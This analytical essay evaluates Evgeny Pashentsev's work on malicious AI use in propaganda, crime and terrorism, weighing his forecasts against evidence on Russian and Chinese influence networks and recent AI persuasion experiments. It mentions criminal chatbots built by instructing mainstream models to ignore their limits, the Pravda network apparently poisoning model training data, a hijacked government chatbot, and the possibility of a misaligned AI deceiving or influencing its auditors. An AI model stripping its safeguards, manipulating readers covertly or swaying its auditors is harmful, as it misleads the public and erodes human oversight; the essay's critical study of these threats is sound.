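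Pashentsev also cites a lawsuit brought by Missouri and Louisiana. Documents from the case described efforts by more than fifty officials in a dozen agencies to make technology companies act against alleged misinformation. This supports his claim that Washington tries to influence what platforms show, though the dispute was about speech inside the United States. In June 2024, after his report came out, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

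### China as a target

Pashentsev, Blekanov and colleagues (2024) report in *Malicious use of artificial intelligence and challenges to psychological security in China* that large numbers of bots spread false claims about the coronavirus in early 2020, some calling it a Chinese weapon and others a weapon against China. They don't say who ran the bots. The contradictory claims could have come from different sponsors, or from one that wanted to cause confusion.

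In the article, the four authors also used a language model called RoBERTa to rate the tone of 496 Fox News articles about AI, published between March 2022 and February 2023. The model rated 86 per cent negative and 14 per cent neutral, leaving none positive. But the negative share was above 80 per cent for every country they searched, including the United States, so the numbers don't show any special hostility towards China.

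The authors acknowledge the negative coverage of American AI, and base their charge of extreme bias on a separate reading of headlines about China. Some of those headlines are alarmist, but a program that rates tone can't show whether they are unfair, because an accurate article about surveillance would also score as negative. Fox News published the articles under its own name, so this isn't an automated campaign. The authors treat such coverage as a first-level threat, a false image of AI.

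They write that China may be at the centre of large covert operations in which AI plays the decisive role, and that "specific facts" may become known much later. Covert operations do often come to light late. In June 2024, Reuters reported that the US military had used fake accounts in 2020 and 2021 to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine. That makes the general suspicion of Washington reasonable, but Reuters didn't describe AI as playing a decisive role, and the possibility that evidence will emerge later doesn't support the article's claim that it does.

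### Russian and Chinese operations

The 2024 report says much less about Russia's own campaigns. Neither its introduction nor its chapter on Russia describes a Russian state operation as established fact. The chapter mentions interference in the 2016 US election only as an American accusation, in a passage that calls RT and Sputnik's objections to Google's ranking policy "legitimate". The chapter's focus on threats to Russia partly explains the omission, but the introduction covers threats worldwide and discusses American conduct at length.

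The chapter gives RT's side, citing its editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, who said Google's own statement confirmed that it had found no manipulation of its platform by RT. The Kremlin has consistently denied interfering in foreign elections. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind the Internet Research Agency, a "troll factory" in St Petersburg, undermined that denial in November 2022 when he said publicly that he had interfered in US elections and would do so again. He was not a state official, so his admission doesn't prove that the Kremlin gave the orders.

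American investigators allege a more direct link in a later case. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts that belonged to a Russian bot farm. According to its affidavits, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT led development of the bot farm's software from 2022. The department also alleges that in early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation whose members could use the bots, with the Kremlin's approval and money. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), a joint warning with Canadian and Dutch agencies, identified the software as Meliorator.

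The bots posed as Americans, including a resident of Minneapolis. Three of the four posts that the Justice Department described carried videos of Putin giving his views on the war or on Eastern Europe's borders. In these examples, the operators used AI mainly to invent the people who shared the message. The department did not say how many real users saw the posts. The affidavits supported search warrants, so they did not have to meet the standard of proof of a criminal trial.

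Hanhijärvi's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) takes a wider view, using evidence up to September 2025. She wrote it for Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that serves 35 states, the EU and NATO. Networks linked to Russia and China have used AI since at least 2022, mostly to do more of what they already did: write articles and comments, translate them, make profile pictures and clone voices. She finds that most of these operations attracted little genuine engagement. This finding is more credible because Hybrid CoE was set up to counter such threats and has little reason to play them down. Hanhijärvi also cites leaked documents in which Russian operators counted Western media attention as a measure of success, so alarmed coverage of a failed campaign can help the people running it.

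CopyCop, a Russian network, has set up more than 300 websites since early 2025, disguised as local news outlets, political parties and fact-checkers, according to Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*. OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) identifies the models behind it as versions of Meta's Llama 3. The operators run these models on their own machines, so no AI company can close their account.

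Propaganda can grow in volume without losing quality. ScienceBlog's *AI supercharges Russian propaganda machine without losing its punch* describes a study of a Russian propaganda site that covered nearly twice the range of topics after it adopted AI. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that readers found the new articles as credible as the old ones.

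Another Russian network, Pravda, may not be meant for human readers. It publishes thousands of articles a day on more than 200 fake sites, which Hanhijärvi describes as largely unappealing to people. Chatbots and Wikipedia articles have nevertheless cited them. She thinks the network has manipulated the data that language models learn from, but accepts that it is hard to prove this was the plan. Pashentsev had warned in 2024 that compromised AI systems were filling training data with synthetic material, but he presented this as part of a Western "neocolonial" digital order.

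The closest known match to Pashentsev's whole chain of automation comes from China. Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a company with close ties to the Chinese security services and military, describe a system that monitors the feelings of individual social media users, generates content for each of them and can converse with them in real time. Hanhijärvi says China has used it to monitor public opinion and create operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. The documents contain more detail about the system's capabilities than about its results.

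Another Chinese operation, Spamouflage, is a network of thousands of fake accounts that Hanhijärvi links to China's Ministry of Public Security. Its accounts have posed as American voters and used AI-generated newsreaders against Taiwanese officials. Most Chinese operations that used AI had very little impact, but one group of more than 30 pro-China YouTube accounts drew over 120 million views.

### Extremists

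The 2019 article describes two hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one, attackers combine sentiment analysis with chatbots to find and deceive victims. In the other, they time violence to coincide with predicted unrest and use bots to spread false claims about who was responsible. The wider aim in both is to destroy trust in governments or provoke governments into rash action against each other.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev say that terrorists had already used AI in physical attacks, citing drones as an example. This overstates the role of AI at the time, because most drones that terrorists had flown by 2019 were ordinary remote-controlled models. Some of the proposed defences also carry risks. For example, Bazarkina and Pashentsev suggest that public events may need official certificates so that people can check that the events are real. A government could stop a protest by refusing to certify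 it, although they insist that monitoring should not infringe democratic rights.

Extremists' known uses of AI are serious, but they involve one tool at a time and fall well short of a system that gauges a population's mood, predicts unrest and directs a campaign around an attack. In 2024 supporters of Islamic State released news bulletins with AI-generated presenters, and Europol's terrorism report for 2025 describes extremists using generative AI to make propaganda. US investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had consulted an AI chat program about explosives.

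### Criminals

Criminals can measure their success more easily than propagandists because they can count their earnings. The International Center's 2024 report names two language models that appeared on the dark web in 2023, WormGPT and FraudGPT. FraudGPT had no built-in controls to make it refuse questions about crime. It cost from $200 a month to $1,700 a year, and its developer advertised more than 3,000 confirmed sales and reviews. Pashentsev attributes that number to the developer but gives no independent count. Sellers on criminal forums have reason to exaggerate, and customers they cheat are unlikely to report them to the police.

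In researchers' tests, FraudGPT drafted a phishing email, and WormGPT wrote a message pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. The testers called the WormGPT message "remarkably persuasive". The tools could therefore write a plausible scam, but the testers' opinion of the text doesn't show how many victims would pay.

Pashentsev also repeats the claim that the two models were created specifically for crime and trained on data about malicious software. But in 2025 the security company Cato Networks found later products sold under the WormGPT name that ran on two mainstream models, Grok and Mixtral, with instructions to ignore their usual limits.

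Pashentsev's figures on bots come from Arkose Labs, a company that sells protection against them. It recorded that fake accounts on dating services rose by more than 36,000 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2023. The starting number was probably very low, as with Sumsub's deepfake figures. Arkose also reported that bot attacks across all the industries it covers rose by about 167 per cent between the first and second quarters.

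The article on China describes a smaller case, in which police in Gansu province detained a man in May 2023 who had used ChatGPT to write a false story about a train killing nine road workers. The story appeared on 21 accounts and received 15,000 views. The article places the case at the third level of threat, under deepfakes, a term it stretches to include machine-generated text. But the man wanted to make money, which would point to the second level by Pashentsev's own definitions.

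An attacker can also take over a bot that people already use. In 2021, the chatbot on Gosuslugi, Russia's online portal for public services, began telling users that the coronavirus did not exist and threatening vaccinated people with death. The authorities blamed a cyberattack. Bazarkina and Pashentsev cite the case as proof that a hijacked chatbot can threaten a whole country's psychological security. They don't report how many people saw the messages, but the attackers had a receptive audience, which most bot networks fail to get, because people had opened the chat to get information from the state.

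## Pashentsev's forecasts compared with the evidence

Pashentsev surveyed other experts about the future of malicious AI in 2021 and 2022, and set out his own expectations in April 2024. Enough time has passed to check several of them, and experiments from 2026 test the one most important to his theory, that AI will become good at changing people's minds.

### The expert surveys

Nineteen experts from ten countries answered Pashentsev's first questionnaire, which had 13 questions about the main threats, countermeasures, international cooperation and Northeast Asia. Ten expected malicious use of AI to raise the threat to international psychological security "significantly" by 2030, and nine expected it to do so "noticeably". Pashentsev reports that nobody chose "only slightly" or "no influence". A year later, 25 experts from twelve countries took part in a second survey. Pashentsev's 2022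 column announcing that survey doesn't include a breakdown of their forecasts for 2030.

Panels like these can't show what experts in general believe. Pashentsev calls the first survey "targeted", meaning that he chose whom to ask, and people who choose to study malicious AI are likely to think it a serious problem. The near-even split between "significantly" and "noticeably" is even weaker evidence, since one more person could have reversed it and there is no agreed difference in degree between the two words.

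The written answers are more useful than the totals because readers can judge the reasoning. In Pashentsev's report on the first survey, Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay warned about "emotional AI", software that estimates people's feelings from text, voice, video and body sensors. They considered the methods behind commercial products weak and feared that companies would try to fix them by collecting even more data about people's lives. This warning is specific enough to check against what companies do.

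A bigger panel's forecasts could still have depended on how the questions were worded. Pashentsev cites a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of all human occupations, the date for the same 50 per cent chance was 2116, which is 69 years later, even though the two events sound almost identical.

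### What Pashentsev forecast in 2024

In his 2024 article for the Russian International Affairs Council, Pashentsev defines the short term as three years and the medium term as lasting until 2040. His "conservative" scenario for both periods is rapid growth of narrow AI, which prepares the way for human-level AI. He expects the threat to grow at all three of his levels, with more methods, larger audiences and more frequent attacks. Some of the figures in his work are other people's forecasts, and the table lists them separately from his own.

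| Forecast | Whose | Period | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to AI may become panic, with ultra-radical movements for and against it | Pashentsev | Coming years | Too loosely worded to fail |
| Open models will match GPT-4 | Pashentsev | One year | Correct |
| GPT-5 will hack any website | Pashentsev | One year | Late, and too sweeping |
| Chatbots and avatars will manipulate people in highly personal ways | Pashentsev | Short to medium term | Strong for conversation, weak for personalisation |
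| An AI speaker will move audiences more than any human | Pashentsev | No date | No known case |
| Unemployment caused by AI may destabilise politics | Pashentsev | Medium term | Not yet due |
| AI will generate 90 per cent of online content | Quoted from others | By 2026 | No agreed measure |
| Machines have a 10 per cent chance of outperforming humans at every task | Quoted from a survey | By 2027 | Not yet due |

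Pashentsev imagines sects that await a superintelligence to save or eliminate humanity, and "new Luddites" whom malicious actors could exploit. He says only that such movements cannot be ruled out, so their absence would not prove him wrong. He also expects that negative attitudes toward AI may strengthen, which is easier to check, at least in the United States. He cites a Pew Research Center finding that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023. Pew found 50 per cent in June 2025, so concern remained high but had stopped growing.

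In Pashentsev's most dramatic scenario, an AI avatar gives a fiery speech online about its life as a slave and asks the public to help free it. The audience is close to tears, although the speech is someone's bad joke. Pashentsev thinks corrupt politicians could use the same skill with far worse results.

The forecast about online content appears in the introduction to the 2024 report by the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting. Pashentsev quotes it from other writers without saying what counts as content. His theory is about what people read, which a million unopened AI-written articles would hardly affect, even though they would dominate a count of pages.

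### Gato, GPT-4 and the 2024 election

In his 2022 column, Pashentsev wrote that Gato, an AI agent built by Google's DeepMind, "could outperform human experts in 450 tasks". DeepMind's paper, *A Generalist Agent*, reports only that Gato scored over half of expert level on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. On that scale, random actions score 0 per cent and the expert scores 100 per cent. Most of the experts were AI programs trained for a single task, not people.

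Pashentsev seriously overstated what Gato could do, but his reason for mentioning it still holds. He argued that a single general agent would make psychological operations cheaper because it could send messages and hold conversations at the same time, and later AI agents can do both.

Pashentsev correctly forecast that open models would catch up with GPT-4 within a year. Three months later, in July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version performed about as well as GPT-4 on standard tests.

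His linked forecast, that GPT-5 would be out by then and would "hack any site", was less successful. He based it on an experiment at the University of Illinois in which GPT-4 broke into 73.3 per cent of websites that researchers had built for the purpose, GPT-3.5 broke into 6.7 per cent and open models into none. Success against such test sites is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended bank. GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, later than he expected, and could not hack every site. But he was right that AI systems would get better at hacking. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, counts hacking among the abilities at which they are becoming good.

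Pashentsev also expected the US election of November 2024 to be a lesson for other countries. He argued that because few voters were undecided, a skilful deepfake could win over enough of them to decide the result. He described an exercise in New York in which former officials and technology executives rehearsed an attack. In their scenario, fake phone calls told elderly voters in Arizona that militia threats had closed polling places, while fake videos from Miami showed poll workers dumping ballots. The fakes went viral before the authorities understood what was happening.

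Events resembling each part of that scenario occurred, mostly without AI. In October 2024 US agencies blamed Russia for a video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania. The video was staged rather than deepfaked, and local officials quickly exposed it. On election day, emailed hoax bomb threats briefly closed some polling places. The clearest deepfake had come in January, when a clone of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, which Biden won easily. Nobody has shown that a deepfake decided the presidential election. Pashentsev was right that such tricks were coming, but he overestimated how much the attackers would need AI.

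### Whether AI itself could be malicious

Pashentsev distinguishes human-level AI, which could do any task as well as a person or better, from "strong AI", which would also have some equivalent of human consciousness, with desires, intentions and a will. He defines will as a command to oneself to fulfil a desire. He argues that until strong AI exists, all malice in the use of AI comes from human beings, but that a strong AI could itself become malicious, especially if it developed under harmful influences.

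This follows almost automatically from his definitions. Malice requires an intention to harm, so a system without intentions can't be malicious, however capable it is, though it could still be very dangerous. Pashentsev says that if an AI could create scientific knowledge faster than any human, some of that knowledge could destroy society "even without the participation of malicious actors".

His scheme is harder to apply to an AI that pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Such a system might deceive people to reach that goal, whether or not it has anything like consciousness. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, warn that AI with misaligned objectives could influence the people who audit it. No human would have intended that harm, and the AI need not be "strong" in Pashentsev's sense. By his definition this would not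 be malicious use, although it could affect the auditors' minds in the same way.

He expects strong AI to follow soon after human-level AI becomes widely available. He predicts that someone will ask a human-level AI to design a strong one, and that it will probably succeed very quickly. The distinction between human-level and strong AI is therefore less reassuring.

### Persuasion in conversation

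Hackenburg and colleagues also provide the best evidence for Pashentsev's forecast that chatbots would become effective persuaders. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers.

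In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by about 7 pence.

The experiments suggest that volume, speed and credibility are less separate than they appear in Pashentsev's list of advantages. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 without them. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

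In one respect, this is more worrying than the emotional speaker Pashentsev describes, because a propagandist needs only a steady supply of plausible claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI model that argued for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase.

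The evidence gives less support to the emotional scenario. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 12 points when it offered facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade. Removing the persuasive intent did not detectably weaken the effect. None of these experiments tested a moving speech to a crowd, which may work quite differently from a private text exchange. AI is known to persuade through argument, but there is no comparable evidence that it can persuade through oratory.

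Personalisation also looks less important than Pashentsev expected. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion and found that all of them changed attitudes. Tailoring messages to individuals, or letting people interact with the AI, added little to the effect of one generic message. The later experiments do not conflict with the finding on tailoring, but they found conversation more persuasive than this study did, perhaps because newer models can produce much more information.

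Much of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also wore off. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. An attacker who needs lasting change would therefore have to keep people talking, and the original conversations already lasted a median of 14 minutes with people who had signed up for a paid study.

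Getting that attention outside a study is difficult. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion in the real world, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This lack of evidence is less telling for covert campaigns, because a successful one would try to leave none. But open political campaigns have no reason to hide a method that works, and they haven't shown a large effect either.

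CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that American campaigns in the midterm elections were experimenting with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, mostly to hear from more of them but sometimes to persuade them. This resembles the automated campaign volunteer that Pashentsev described in 2024.

Campaigns send such messages, but that doesn't show that the messages win votes. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that language models persuaded people more effectively than standard campaign advertisements. Outside a survey, though, voters can ignore a campaign's text.

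### Hidden campaigns

Pashentsev particularly stresses concealment, writing that AI makes hidden campaigns of perception management more dangerous and that the danger "will only increase in the future". In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested one kind of hidden campaign in realistic conditions. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

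Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot could argue only when the user raised the subject, which may have happened rarely. This limits what the experiment can show about how persuasive each message was, but a real attacker would face the same constraint. Kalla and his co-authors conclude that survey experiments, which put everyone into a persuasive conversation, probably overstate the risk to democracies.

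This is strong evidence against treating hidden campaigns as the most dangerous kind. It does not quite refute what Pashentsev wrote, because he compared hidden campaigns that use AI with hidden campaigns that don't, while the experiment compared covert with open persuasion. A tiny effect could also matter if it reached enough people, since Yoon won in South Korea by less than one percentage point. But an attacker would need control of a chatbot that much of the country uses to apply that method to a whole electorate, so the company that runs the chatbot would be a likelier culprit than an outside bot operator.

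Concealment also takes several forms. The covert chatbot hid its intent to persuade, while a bot that poses as a voter from Minneapolis may argue openly and hide only who is behind it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests why an operator might want to hide both. In the experiment, telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on all 60 British policy issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A simple label had only a small effect.

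The benefit of disclosure may depend on the subject. In the conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably make it less persuasive. Together, these results suggest that concealment helps keep some audiences off their guard but does not itself persuade them. The most worrying case is probably a disguised speaker making an open argument, though an operator would still have to find people willing to listen.

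### The proposed remedies

Most of Pashentsev's remedies are political. He wants states, especially technologically advanced ones, to cooperate against antisocial actors, and calls for public and private support for research that combines the technical and social sciences. He also argues for more effective international control of the largest digital platforms. He thinks schools should teach children to use AI to develop their abilities and sense of responsibility, rather than to get ready-made answers.

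Pashentsev also calls for technological sovereignty for the BRICS countries, meaning their own chips, AI systems and channels of communication. Since 2020 he has proposed a network that would translate the countries' leading media and research journals into one another's languages, so that their readers could communicate without relying on American technology companies or the English language. Better machine translation has made the idea practical.

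Sovereignty would protect these countries against foreign companies, but not against their own governments. Pashentsev concedes that malicious actors inside the BRICS countries could distort local AI systems. He considers cooperation urgent, but he also thinks Western elites are unlikely to give up their pursuit of domination without radical change, for example through "anti-oligarchic transformations". If he is right, cooperation may have to wait for a social transformation that he can't expect soon.

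The persuasion experiments suggest remedies that could work sooner. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Education alone looks less promising, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were poor at recognising false claims. But model safeguards depend on the AI companies that Pashentsev distrusts, and operators can remove them from open models they run themselves. Open models, about which his forecast was correct, therefore limit what the companies can do and leave some of the work to the police and to governments willing to cooperate.
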